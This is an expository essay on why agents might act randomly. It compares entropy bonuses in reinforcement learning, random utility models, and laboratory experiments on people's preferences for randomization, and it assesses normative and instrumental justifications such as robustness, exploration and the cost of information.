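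The match extends to choices between menus. An agent that expects future Gumbel shocks also places extra value on a room with more actions, since the best of several draws tends to be higher than a single draw. In the earlier two-room example at α = 1, it too values the rooms at 1.193 and 1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that formally equivalent models need not support the same inferences.

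### Evidence beyond frequencies

Other offers can separate some of these explanations. The table compares four agents that all pick A 73.1% of the time when A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. One makes random mistakes and expects to keep making them. The last column is the value of letting a machine choose that picks A with the same probability but can't see any shocks.

| Source of the randomness | Value of choosing freely | Value of letting the machine choose |
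|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus that includes the machine's randomness | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| Entropy bonus for the agent's own choices only | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Gumbel shocks | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Random mistakes | 0.731 | 0.731 |

If each agent could also take A for certain, which is worth 1, the error-prone agent would sacrifice up to 0.269 in value to give up its freedom to choose, while the others would sacrifice up to 0.313 to keep it. Only the agent that values the machine's randomness would sacrifice any value to have the machine.

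An entropy bonus for the agent's own choices and Gumbel shocks still produce the same choice probabilities. Repeating the question can separate them if each shock lasts across the repetitions. Someone whose suitcase is heavy this morning should give the same answer three times in a row, while an agent with an entropy bonus should keep varying its answers. But if a new shock arrives with every question, repetition can't separate them.

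### Asking people the same question three times

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2015, published in 2017) reports an experiment in which subjects were told that questions would be repeated and could pay to have a coin flip decide for them. Eighty undergraduates chose between pairs of lotteries that paid tokens, worth 5 cents each, according to the roll of a four-sided die. The experimenters paid for only one of these choices, picked at random, so subjects had no reason to diversify across them.

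Ten pairs came up three times each, far apart and without warning. Each pair also came up once more with a third option, paying one token to have a simulated coin choose the lottery. Later, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the experimenters told the students so in advance.

The share of students who changed their answer to at least one question was 90% with distant repetitions and 71% with announced ones. Almost all the variation came from four "hard" questions, such as a choice between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94. The students almost never changed their answer when one lottery was clearly better. Twenty-nine percent of them chose the coin at least once. Most of those who reported varying their answers to announced repetitions said they did so deliberately, often to hedge.

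The 71% is less striking than it looks, because one changed answer is enough to count. Someone who picked one lottery 90% of the time, with independent noise each time a question was asked, would have a 72% chance of changing at least one answer across the four hard questions. On any one hard question, between 33% and 48% of students changed their answer. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out new shocks on each announced repetition. The coin is better evidence against random utility, since an agent that knows its current utilities has no reason to pay for a random choice between them. But refusing the coin is weak evidence against a taste for randomness, because people can randomize in their heads for free.

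Adamo and Coricelli's *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, a replication that recorded mouse movements, found that 84% of participants varied their answers in distant repetitions and 65% did in announced ones. In announced repetitions, the path of the mouse became much straighter after the first answer, as if participants were carrying out a plan. The path did not straighten this way in distant repetitions, so the two kinds of variation may have different causes.

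*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) also reviews evidence from outside the laboratory. German university applicants had to submit several rankings at once, knowing that only one, picked at random, would count, and 14% submitted inconsistent rankings with no strategic reason. The review also mentions early results in which people who liked randomizing over gains disliked it over losses. An entropy bonus can't explain that reversal, because subtracting the same amount from every utility leaves the softmax unchanged.

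### Do people carry out the mixtures they ask for?

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that most inconsistency comes from noise, which has more effect when two options are close in value. They point out that in the 2015 experiment, the average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. Noise should therefore matter most in the hard questions, which were also the ones that seemed to prompt deliberate randomization.

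In their first experiment, 103 students in Zurich answered 37 lottery questions four times each, with the repetitions spread out. They then saw each question again and could choose a four-ball urn that would select the first lottery with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the students had answered inconsistently because they wanted a particular mixture, the share of times they chose the first lottery should match the probability they chose with the urn.

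Students chose a real mixture in 945 cases, and their earlier choices had the same proportions in only 15% of them. Even someone who wanted a 75% mixture and made four independent random choices would match it exactly only 42% of the time. Across the mixtures students chose, independent randomization would have matched in about 41% of cases on average, still far more than 15%. When students asked for 75% of the lottery with the higher average payoff, they had chosen that lottery every time in 71% of the earlier sets of answers.

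This is good evidence that deliberate mixing doesn't explain ordinary inconsistency. It is weaker evidence about announced repetitions, which the experiment didn't include, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that those show some preference for randomizing when the opportunity is obvious. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) dispute the noise account in *Beyond Noise*. They link randomization to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries rather than to difficulty.

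Another experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues varied the price of the coin. Its 221 participants chose the coin 11.9% of the time when it was free, 5.9% when it cost 10 pence, and 3.8% when it cost 30 or 50 pence. Three quarters never paid for a coin, so only a minority seem willing to give up money for a random choice.

In *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026), 900 online participants first mixed two lotteries in any proportion they liked, and later divided weight between one of those lotteries and their own mixture. Anyone who had strictly preferred the mixture should have put all the weight on it the second time. In the main version, only 14.8% of the relevant answers came close to this, fewer than the 18.2% expected from random answers. Noisy choice, in which people lean toward the same lottery both times, fitted 75.7% of the answers, including some that also fitted a strict preference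 for the mixture. But random answers would have fitted noisy choice 60% to 69% of the time.

An agent with an entropy bonus would also count as a noisy chooser in this test. If the two lotteries are worth 1 and 0 and α = 1, it chooses the better lottery with probability 73%, which makes the mixture worth 0.73. When offered the better lottery or that mixture, it randomizes again and chooses the better lottery with probability 57%. Adeney's result is therefore evidence against a preference for one particular mixture, but not against a taste for choosing randomly.

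### Changing the stakes

Multiplying the payoffs is a more direct test of scale. If a person has a fixed temperature in units of money and picks one lottery 60% of the time, raising all the payoffs tenfold should increase this to 98%. The chance that they give different answers when asked the same question three times should fall from 72% to 5%. When Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one hard question at ten times the original stakes, half of the participants still gave different answers, about as many as at the original stakes.

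Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead halved the payoffs in half of the questions. Their 225 participants chose a free coin in 5.5% of these questions, compared with 4.7% at full stakes. A fixed temperature predicts an increase, but this one was small.

These results suggest that the randomness of people's choices depends less on the stakes than a fixed temperature in money would imply. People may behave more like the soft actor-critic agent with an entropy target, whose temperature rises with its rewards. Other explanations are that ten times the money may be worth less than ten times as much to a person, and that someone exactly indifferent between two lotteries will stay indifferent at any scale.

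### How hedging differs from an entropy bonus

Under a softmax, adding an option to a menu can only lower the probability of each existing option. This property is called regularity, and every random utility model satisfies it too. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) prove that people who randomize to hedge must sometimes violate it. The agent in their model randomizes to obtain a better overall lottery, not because it values randomness itself.

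Suppose an agent judges every lottery by two standards and counts only the lower score. Lottery P scores 10 and 0, Q scores 0 and 10, and R scores 4.9 on both. An even mixture of P and Q scores 5 on both, so the agent picks P half the time and never picks R. If Q is no longer available, any chance of picking P lowers the second score below 4.9, so the agent always picks R. Removing Q lowers the probability of P from 50% to zero.

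Finding this pattern would rule out both an entropy bonus and Gumbel shocks as the full explanation. It wouldn't distinguish between them, because all the models in the family studied by Fudenberg and colleagues also satisfy regularity. Experiments have found many violations of regularity, but some occur when researchers add an option that is clearly worse than another. Hedging can't explain those, because the best mixture never includes a clearly worse option.

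### The same tests on a trained agent

The experimenter usually knows a trained agent's reward function, so the frequencies of its actions within a room reveal the temperature at which it acts. Its choice of room can reveal the temperature in its values, which may be different. In the earlier two-room example, the experimenter can vary the reward in the single-action room. An agent with an entropy reward should be indifferent between the rooms when the single action is worth 0.5 + α ln 2. If it is indifferent at 0.85, α is about 0.5. An agent trained with only an entropy cost should be indifferent at 0.5, however randomly it acts inside the other room. The agent needs to see the current reward in its observations, or the experimenter has to retrain it for each reward tested.

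Offering the agent a coin to flip is less informative. A standard maximum-entropy agent gets a bonus only for its own randomness, so it wouldn't give anything up for a device that randomizes on its behalf, but an active inference agent that favors varied outcomes might.

Telling the agent that a choice is being repeated would require giving it a record of its recent choices. If it has an entropy bonus and no other reason to change its answer, its choices should be independent, so picking A twice wouldn't make B more likely. If the agent tended to switch after repeating itself, that would suggest it was aiming for a particular mixture of A and B.

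Two further tests are easier with software than with people. The first is to switch off sampling, so the agent always takes its most likely action. If it still gives up reward to enter the room with more actions, noise at the moment of choice can't be the reason. The second is to train agents with an action that exactly duplicates an existing one. An agent with an ordinary entropy reward would give up reward for the duplicate. An agent whose shocks were attached to outcomes would not, because both actions lead to the same outcome and so receive the same shock.

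## Whether randomness can be a goal in its own right

Even if tests like these showed that an agent gives up reward to act randomly, and that noise and hidden shocks don't explain it, it would still be unclear whether it is sensible to want randomness for its own sake. Ordinary decision theory gives no reason to want it.

### A mixture is never better than its best part

Expected utility is an average weighted by probability, so a mixture of two options is never worth more than the better one. Zollman (2020) explains in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that an expected utility maximizer will flip a coin between two options only if it is indifferent between them. In that case, flipping a fair coin, flipping a biased coin and picking an option without a coin are equally good. The theory therefore never requires flipping a coin, yet people sometimes go out of their way to flip one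 and often want it to be fair.

An agent with an entropy bonus of weight α assigns a value of 1 + α ln 2 to a fair coin flip between two actions worth 1 each. At α = 1 this is 1.693, so the agent would give up as much as 0.693 units of reward to flip the coin instead of always taking the same action.

This conflicts with independence, one of the consistency principles behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If you prefer one gamble to another, independence requires you to keep that preference when someone mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportions. The usual argument is that a coin flip could first determine whether you get the third gamble. If you do, the two mixtures give you the same thing, and if you don't, you face the original choice, where you already have a preference.

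Suppose α = 1, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers B to A. Mixing B half and half with itself gives B, which is still worth 1. Mixing A half and half with B gives an expected reward of 0.75 plus an entropy bonus of 0.693, for a total of 1.443, so the agent's preference reverses. With rewards ten times as large, the mixtures are worth 10 and 8.193, and this reversal disappears. But at any temperature above zero, the agent still prefers an even split between two equally good actions to either one alone, so larger rewards make the violation smaller without removing it.

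### After the coin lands

Zollman raises a further problem for an agent that strictly prefers a coin flip to one of the options the coin might select. If the coin selects that option, the agent is worse off by its own standards than before the flip. It would rather not have seen the result and would like to flip again.

One of Zollman's examples is a traveler choosing between a short layover and a long one. The short layover is worth 1 if the first flight is on time and 0 if it is late. Suppose the long one is worth 0.3 if the flight is on time and 0.5 if it is late. The traveler knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility within that range. The short layover scores 0.30, the long one scores 0.34, and flipping a fair coin to choose between them scores 0.37, so the traveler flips. If the coin selects the short layover,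 the traveler wishes they had booked the long one, because it scores higher.

An agent with an entropy bonus can avoid this regret if it treats entropy as already received. Entropy is the average of −log π(a), so we can credit the agent with −α log π(a) for taking an action a that had probability π(a). As we saw earlier, reward plus this credit is the same for every action under the best policy, so the agent has nothing to regret. It would still give up some reward for another flip, but to gain more entropy rather than out of regret over the last result.

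Strangely, though, the worse action earns a larger bonus because the agent was less likely to take it. A serious mistake therefore does not lower the agent's total score if it was rare enough.

### Putting probabilities into the outcome

A more general form of this defense is that independence applies to complete outcomes, and "A, taken with certainty" and "A, taken with a probability of one half" are arguably different outcomes. If the first is worth 1 and the second 1.693, the agent is maximizing expected utility after all.

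Sometimes there is a good reason to include the random choice in the description of an outcome, because that choice matters to someone. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to picking a child, because the child who loses will have had a fair chance.

With an entropy bonus, it is harder to say what the probabilities add. Two agents could press the same buttons in the same order, with the same effects, and only one would earn a bonus, solely because it might have pressed other buttons. Anyone who defends randomness as a goal in its own right has to explain why that possibility matters even when it changes nothing that happens.

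The reply also weakens the axiom. Utility now depends on the agent's policy as well as on what happens, and an agent can't use its own choices to mix these outcomes freely. For example, it can't bring about "A, taken with a probability of one half" 90% of the time by choosing A more often, because that would change the probability in the description. Independence then places almost no limits on how the agent divides probability between its own actions. Even an agent that insisted on picking A exactly 37% of the time would count as maximizing expected utility if we assigned a utility of 1 to every outcome of a policy that does so and 0 to every other outcome. The entropy bonus is much more specific, but its restrictions come from the entropy formula and not from the axiom.

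The independence axiom still constrains how the agent evaluates chance events outside its control. If the environment flips a coin to decide which of two situations the agent will face, a standard maximum-entropy agent values the flip at the average of the two soft values, as the axiom requires. Pitis's axioms for the entropy bonus make the same distinction between the agent's own randomness and the environment's. This distinction doesn't justify the active inference agent's preference for an 80/20 lever over one that always gave its favorite outcome, because the randomness came from the lever.

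### What an entropy bonus can and can't express

The conflict with independence has a counterpart in reinforcement learning theory. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. They treat an objective as a ranking of the policies in an environment. One method can express another if it can produce every ranking the other can, in every environment. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods.

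The standard method uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and sums it with discounting. A regularized objective adds or subtracts a function of the policy's action probabilities in each state the agent visits. The entropy bonus is one example.

To see why a Markov reward can't replace an entropy bonus, take an environment with a single choice between A and B, which both earn 1. At α = 1, always choosing A is worth 1, always choosing B is worth 1, and an even split is worth 1.693. Now try to reproduce this ranking with an ordinary utility function, which may give any number to any complete trajectory. If it gives f(A) to one trajectory and f(B) to the other, the even split gets the average of the two, which can't be higher than both. A sum of Markov rewards is one such function, so it can't reproduce the ranking either. (In the published proof, entropy is a penalty and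 the mixture comes last, but the reasoning is the same.)

The entropy bonus differs from an ordinary reward because the credit it gives for taking an action, −α log π(a), changes when the policy changes.

Regularized objectives also have limits. Suppose an agent alternates between two states regardless of its actions, starts in either with equal probability, and chooses A or B at each step. Its goal is to act differently in the two states. If AB denotes the policy that chooses A in the first state and B in the second, the goal ranks AB and BA equally, and both above AA and BB.

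With a Markov reward, what the agent earns in one state here doesn't depend on how it acts in the other. Because AB beats AA, B must be better than A in the second state. But because BA beats BB, A must be better than B in that same state, which is a contradiction. Regularization doesn't help, since it also applies to the action probabilities of one state at a time. A reward machine can express this goal because it records earlier events and so can reward the agent for changing its action. A logical formula can also express it by requiring that B always follows A and A always follows B.

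This example shows that variety and randomness are different. An agent that follows AB does something different at every step, yet its policy has zero entropy, so an entropy bonus doesn't reward its variety.

A discounted objective also can't express some goals based on long-run average reward. Suppose actions A and B both lead from one state to a second, where the agent can stay forever or go back. If only the long-run average counts, an agent that stays forever is indifferent between A and B, because it uses one of them at most once. An agent that keeps going back may do better with A. A discounted objective counts even that single use, so the two actions can't be equal under it in one case and unequal in the other.

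Subramani and colleagues connect these results to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If an environment has finitely many possible trajectories and no trajectory utility can produce a given ranking of trajectory distributions, that ranking must violate either independence or continuity, an axiom that rules out sudden jumps in preference. Entropy changes continuously with the probabilities, so the entropy bonus violates independence. The researchers leave open whether such cases count against the axioms or the objectives, and they acknowledge that someone who accepts the axioms may see little to gain from going beyond trajectory utilities.

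The most permissive method in their comparison can assign any number to any policy. It can prefer one policy to another because of what the two would do in a state that neither ever reaches. An entropy bonus is less permissive, because it counts only states the agent visits. But if the only defense of the bonus is that utility may depend on the policy, the same defense also covers preferences about states that are never reached.

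### The maximum occupancy principle

A more ambitious defense gives up reward and makes entropy the whole goal. Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona calls this the maximum occupancy principle. According to Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the goal of behavior is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states. Food and safety matter only as means, because an agent that has starved can no longer do anything. The agent chooses its policy to maximize

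V(s) = E[Σ δᵗ (αH(action) + wH(next state))],

where t counts the steps from now. The first entropy is that of the policy in the current state. The second is that of the next state once the agent has chosen its action, and w is its weight, which is zero in most of the simulations.

Three conditions justify the use of entropy. The gain from following a path should be larger when the path is less likely, the gain should change smoothly with the path's probability, and the expected gains from successive parts of a path should add up. Only path entropy, with weights on its action and state parts, meets these conditions.

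The principle also avoids the problem of scale. With w = 0, multiplying α by ten multiplies every policy's value by ten and does not change the ranking of the policies. There is no reward to weigh against entropy, so the designer has no temperature to choose. The agent's behavior depends on the discount factor and on which actions are available in each state.

A small example shows how strongly such agents avoid ending an episode. Suppose an agent has five moves. Four are safe and return it to the same situation, and the fifth kills it, after which its only action is to stay where it is. Death has a value of 0, since a single action has no entropy. At α = 1, the value of being alive satisfies V = ln(4 exp(δV) + 1), and the agent makes the fatal move with probability 1/(4 exp(δV) + 1). If it ignores the future (δ = 0), this probability is 20%. It falls to 5.6% at δ = 0.5 and to about one in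 a million at δ = 0.9.

### What the simulated agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed such an agent in a four-room building with a food source in each room. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. Over 50,000 steps, it filled up on food and then wandered through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went straight to food with little or no randomness. A second agent, which maximized food and made just enough random moves to survive as long as the first, spent most of its time near one food source. A third, which moved entirely at random, starved early.

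In another task, a simulated mouse had to reach food without meeting a cat. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the unguarded food, going clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. An agent that earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive used the same strategy, but up to 90% of its turns were clockwise. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the entropy-seeking agent swung the pole from side to side, while the survival-seeking agent kept it nearly upright. The group also trained a simulated four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. The robot learned to stay on its feet, walk, and sometimes jump and spin.

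These simulations show that an agent without an explicit task can appear to act with purpose. They are weaker evidence that animals have this goal, because the comparison agents had little reason to vary their behavior. A fairer test would include agents that seek both reward and new information.

Giving weight to the entropy of the next state produces odder results. In one version of the four rooms, every action in one room moved the agent to a random neighboring square. With w = 0.3, shortsighted agents were drawn to this room, where they couldn't control their movement. More farsighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't rely on reaching food.

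In another simulation, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time when w was 0, and nearly all the time when w equaled α. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent would have done the same for a machine that rolled around at random, because it valued the pet's freedom only as a source of unpredictable states.

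### A comparison with active inference

In these simulations, the active inference agents always took the best-scoring action, so they varied their behavior only when actions tied for best. In September 2026, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* reported a comparison with active inference agents that choose actions through a softmax, at a range of policy precisions γ.

The environment was a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Agents could store up to 30 units of energy, lost one per step and gained 15 from food. At each step, a full source had a 20% chance of becoming empty, and an empty one had the same chance of refilling. An agent could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. The active inference agent's preferences gave equal probability to all positions and energy levels, except for running out of energy, which had a very low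 probability.

Raising γ made the active inference agent live longer and explore less. At γ = 0.5 it survived 539 steps on average and usually visited both sources. At γ = 10 it survived 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of its time on a single source. The fairest comparison with the maximum occupancy agent is at γ = 0.8, where the two agents lived about equally long and their policies were about equally random.

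| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |

Two agents with equally random policies can use their randomness differently. The active inference agent mostly moved around near food, while the maximum occupancy agent traveled more widely. No precision value made the active inference agent spread its time over the grid as widely as the maximum occupancy agent while living about as long.

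The task's design explains part of the difference. The active inference agent also seeks informative observations, and only the squares with food were informative. The study acknowledges that active inference agents would probably explore more widely if there were something to learn in many places.

The study also used a smaller penalty for death than the agent's stated preferences imply. Those preferences give death a probability of one in a million, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1,382 in expected free energy. The study used 100, which corresponds to a probability of 37%. With the larger penalty, the active inference agent lived much longer but stayed within a smaller area and became almost deterministic when its energy was low. The smaller penalty therefore probably made the agent more exploratory, but it also means that the agent in the table didn't act on its stated preferences.

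The grid is tiny, and Moreno-Bote is an author of both the principle and the comparison. Unsurprisingly, an agent built to spread out its future does well on measures of that spread, but an active inference agent with a high precision did better on survival alone.

### Is entropy really the only goal?

The maximum occupancy agent has no explicit reward for survival, but the entropy formula implicitly includes one. With n actions, a policy's entropy is ln n minus its KL divergence from an even policy. Suppose every living state offers nine actions and death offers one. Maximizing action entropy is then the same as maximizing a reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for each step alive, minus a KL penalty for departing from the even policy. A designer could have specified the same agent as one that seeks survival and prefers to act randomly.

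Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that without the first part, an agent with only the KL penalty moves completely at random and does nothing to avoid death, because choosing every action with equal probability brings the penalty to zero in every state. They take this as a reason to use entropy instead. But it also means that the purposeful behavior in their simulations depends on the number of actions each state offers, not only on a preference for randomness.

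*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats the maximum occupancy principle and active inference as versions of the same problem, in which an agent maximizes entropy under a constraint. According to the 2026 comparison's summary of this view, the main difference is that active inference keeps the agent alive through an explicit constraint, while maximum occupancy does so through an implicit one.

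A defender can answer that the constraint comes from the world. Dead animals have fewer options, so nobody has to add survival as a separate goal. This answer works well for an agent that starves, but less well for the four-legged robot. Its episodes ended when its body touched the ground or rose too high, although a robot lying on the ground can still move its legs. The designers decided that falling would leave it with no options, and the robot learned not to fall. If they had instead given it nine actions that did nothing after a fall, it would have had no reason to stay on its feet.

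The principle's formula also doesn't fully match its stated aim. An agent could tour all four rooms in a fixed order, eating when it needs to and visiting every square. It would occupy the whole building in the everyday sense, but its policy would have zero entropy. An agent that chose between two actions at random, with equal probability, for 1,000 steps would receive 693 nats before discounting. One that strictly alternated between them would receive nothing, although it used each action exactly 500 times. A good plan can therefore achieve a rich and varied life without any randomness. To prefer the random agent, one has to value the paths it could have taken as well as the path it took.

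## Reasons for randomness that serve other goals

An agent that does not value the paths it could have taken may still have reasons to act randomly. Randomness can protect it from an opponent, help it explore, save it effort or memory, or make it easier to train. Each of these aims can lead to an entropy bonus or something close to one, but the temperature means something different in each case.

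### Protection against hostile rewards

Suppose an opponent can change the rewards after seeing the agent's policy but before the agent draws an action. A deterministic policy is easy to exploit, because the opponent only has to target one action. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove that the maximum-entropy objective equals the worst-case expected reward in a game of this kind. For a single choice, with the temperature written in, the proof has four steps:

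1. The opponent picks a distribution q over the actions and changes the reward of each action a from r(a) to r(a) − α log q(a).
2. A policy π then earns E[r] − α E[log q], where both averages are over the actions that π draws.
3. The second term equals αH(π) + α D(π‖q).
4. The KL divergence D(π‖q) is zero when q = π and positive otherwise. The opponent therefore does the most damage by copying the policy, which leaves the agent with E[r] + αH(π).

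This attack is odd because −log q is never negative, so no reward falls. Subtracting α log n from every reward, where n is the number of actions, gives a more natural game. The opponent then raises some rewards and lowers others, and a uniform q leaves them all unchanged. The subtraction doesn't change the best policy for a single choice. The table uses this version, with rewards of 1 and 0 and α = 1.

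| Chance of the better action | Expected reward if nobody interferes | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.307 |
| 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The softmax policy gives up 0.269 in reward when no opponent interferes, but it raises the guaranteed reward from 0.307 to 0.620. The opponent's best move against this policy makes both actions worth exactly 0.620.

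In this game, α measures how far the opponent can change the rewards, so a designer should set it according to the errors or interference they expect. The randomness should last as long as the threat does, including after training. It helps only if the opponent has to act before the agent draws its action, because an opponent that acted afterward could lower the reward of whatever the agent chose.

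Fudenberg and colleagues similarly interpret their family of cost functions as ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. The agent is unsure of its true payoffs and acts as if a hostile Nature will choose them, though large changes are costly to Nature. With the entropy bonus, Nature's cost rises exponentially as it lowers a payoff. The agent randomizes to hedge against Nature's choice, so it must believe that Nature chooses before seeing which action the randomization selects.

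### Protection against a changed environment

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the argument to an opponent that changes how the environment responds to actions. The agent then has to train on a different reward from the one it is meant to secure. If an episode has T steps and every reward r is positive, this pessimistic reward is

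(1/T) log r + H(next state),

where the second term is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen its action.

The inequality in their theorem omits a term for ε, the size of the set of environments the opponent can choose from. With that term included, the expected total reward is at least T·exp(J − ε), where J is the maximum-entropy objective for the pessimistic reward at α = 1. Without it, the theorem would guarantee an expected reward of 3 from a single choice between rewards of 2 and 1, even if the opponent could change nothing.

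The logarithm also removes the effect of the reward scale. Multiplying all the rewards by ten adds the same constant to every policy's objective, so the best policy stays the same. In the single choice between rewards of 2 and 1, the agent picks each action in proportion to its reward, so it takes the better one two thirds of the time. It does the same with 20 and 10. But adding 100 to both rewards makes it choose almost evenly. With an ordinary entropy bonus, multiplying the rewards changes the best policy and adding a constant doesn't, so the theorem can't explain why scale matters there.

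The experiments give some support for a link between temperature and robustness. In one task, a simulated robot pushed a puck to a goal, and Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck partway through. Only the agent trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger shifts. In another task, a robot inserted a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole. The maximum-entropy agent still succeeded with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters, while the standard one failed, and both failed with larger shifts.

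The puck experiment is the better evidence about temperature because it compares several entropy coefficients. Neither experiment shows that future entropy has to count as reward, and Yu and colleagues found that agents trained without that reward can also handle a new obstacle.

### Not knowing what the actions are worth

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the softmax in the standard method doesn't account for the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. The method replaces each unknown reward with its average, so an action that is certainly worth 0 gets the same probability as one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2.

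In their example, an agent chooses among N actions in each of many rounds. The first action earns 1. The second earns either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent learns which after one try. The others earn slightly less than 1. The best plan is to try the second action immediately. If it earns 2, the agent has lost nothing, and if it earns −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with taking the first action, so the average loss is 1.5.

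The table gives the chance of trying the unknown action in the first round when there are 100 actions and the other 98 earn 0.999.

| α | Softmax over average rewards | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91% | 0.92% |
| 1 | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 2 million | 99% |

The softmax does badly at every temperature. Even at a very high temperature, the agent tries the unknown action only about once in 100 rounds. K-learning, the exploration method mentioned earlier, values an action at α log E[exp(r/α)], where E averages over the agent's beliefs about the reward r. At α = 0.1, the unknown action is then worth 1.93.

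The same formula made the earlier agent too optimistic about a coin flip, from which it could learn nothing useful. Here, the agent replaces the optimistic value with the true one after one try and can use it in every later round.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare K-learning with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. In this example, Thompson sampling loses 2 on average and K-learning loses at most 2.2. The loss for the softmax over average rewards grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. The researchers accept that such methods can work very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty.

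### A temperature that falls with uncertainty

K-learning also has a rule for choosing α. At any temperature, its soft value is an upper bound on the reward the agent could expect if it knew the best policy. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) picks the temperature that gives the lowest bound. This choice also minimizes a bound on the loss from not knowing the best policy. In the example with 100 actions, the rule gives α ≈ 0.13 and a 92% chance of trying the unknown action in the first round.

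If n actions look equally good and the agent's uncertainty about each has standard deviation σ, the rule gives α = σ/√(2 ln n). With ten actions and σ = 1, α is 0.47. Multiplying the rewards by ten also multiplies σ and α by ten, so behavior doesn't change. As the agent learns, σ and α fall toward zero, and the agent becomes an ordinary reward maximizer.

An agent can use correct probabilities badly when it has to make several choices in a row. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) describe a corridor whose far end gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability. At each point the agent can continue, for a tiny negative reward, or leave with no reward. Until it knows what is at the end, continuing has a 50% chance of being the best action at every point. If the agent continues with 50% probability, independently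 at each point, it completes a corridor of 20 moves about once in a million episodes. A softmax over average rewards does no better.

Tarbouriech and colleagues instead use the probability that the best policy would take an action, given that it reaches the current state. This probability is 50% at the entrance and 100% everywhere else, because the best policy enters the corridor only if the far end is worth 1. An agent that acts with these probabilities needs two episodes on average to reach the end. Their practical method, VAPOR, approximates the probabilities with a separate temperature for each action in each state, and in the corridor it always continues.

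*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) keeps the optimality variable and adds a second yes-or-no variable for whether the agent is uncertain. The agent maximizes a weighted average of its estimated reward and a measure of its uncertainty, and the weight on uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. It plans with ordinary value iteration, which needs no randomness. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason to try informative actions, but not necessarily at random. In both the 100-action problem and the corridor, the best plan is deterministic.

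### Paying for precision

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun treat the KL penalty for departing from a default policy as a measure of the resources used to process information. The formula is the same, but external constraints, such as the computing time required, now determine α, the penalty per nat.

This explains why the reward scale should matter. If a decision becomes ten times as important and the penalty for thinking stays the same, the agent should think harder and choose more precisely, though some randomness should remain unless precision carries no penalty. Restating the rewards in cents instead of dollars should change nothing, because the penalty must be restated in cents too.

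Precision could take effort. Suppose an agent draws actions evenly from a list of 1,000, of which one has reward r = 1 and the rest have r = 0. It accepts each draw with probability exp((r − 1)/α) and otherwise draws again, so the actions it accepts follow a softmax. At α = 1, it needs 2.7 draws on average and finds the good action 0.27% of the time. At α = 0.1, it needs 957 draws and finds it 96% of the time. But the number of draws grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence, while the standard penalty grows linearly, so a fixed amount of effort per draw wouldn't produce that penalty. Something else about the agent would have to make effort proportional to the divergence in nats.

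For most trained agents, the penalty on precision doesn't reflect a real demand on resources, because a neural network does the same arithmetic to produce an even split as to produce a near-certain choice. In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent at α = 1 preferred a guaranteed loss to a reward that required a precise action. That preference would be sensible if precision really took as many resources as the penalty implies, but it is a mistake if a designer chose α only to help training.

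Christopher Sims introduced a related theory in economics called rational inattention. The agent incurs a penalty for using information about its situation, proportional to the mutual information between the situation and its action. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that such an agent's choice probabilities follow a softmax, with each option weighted by how often the agent chooses it overall.

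Suppose A is better by 1 unit half the time and B is better by 1 unit the other half. If the objective subtracts 1 unit for each nat of information the agent gathers, the agent picks the better option 73.1% of the time. It gains 0.731 on average and loses 0.111 to the information penalty, which leaves 0.620, the same as in the game against an opponent. If A is always better, the agent has nothing to find out and always picks A, whereas an agent with an entropy bonus would still pick B 27% of the time. The inattentive agent's choices vary only because it didn't look closely enough to see which option was better.

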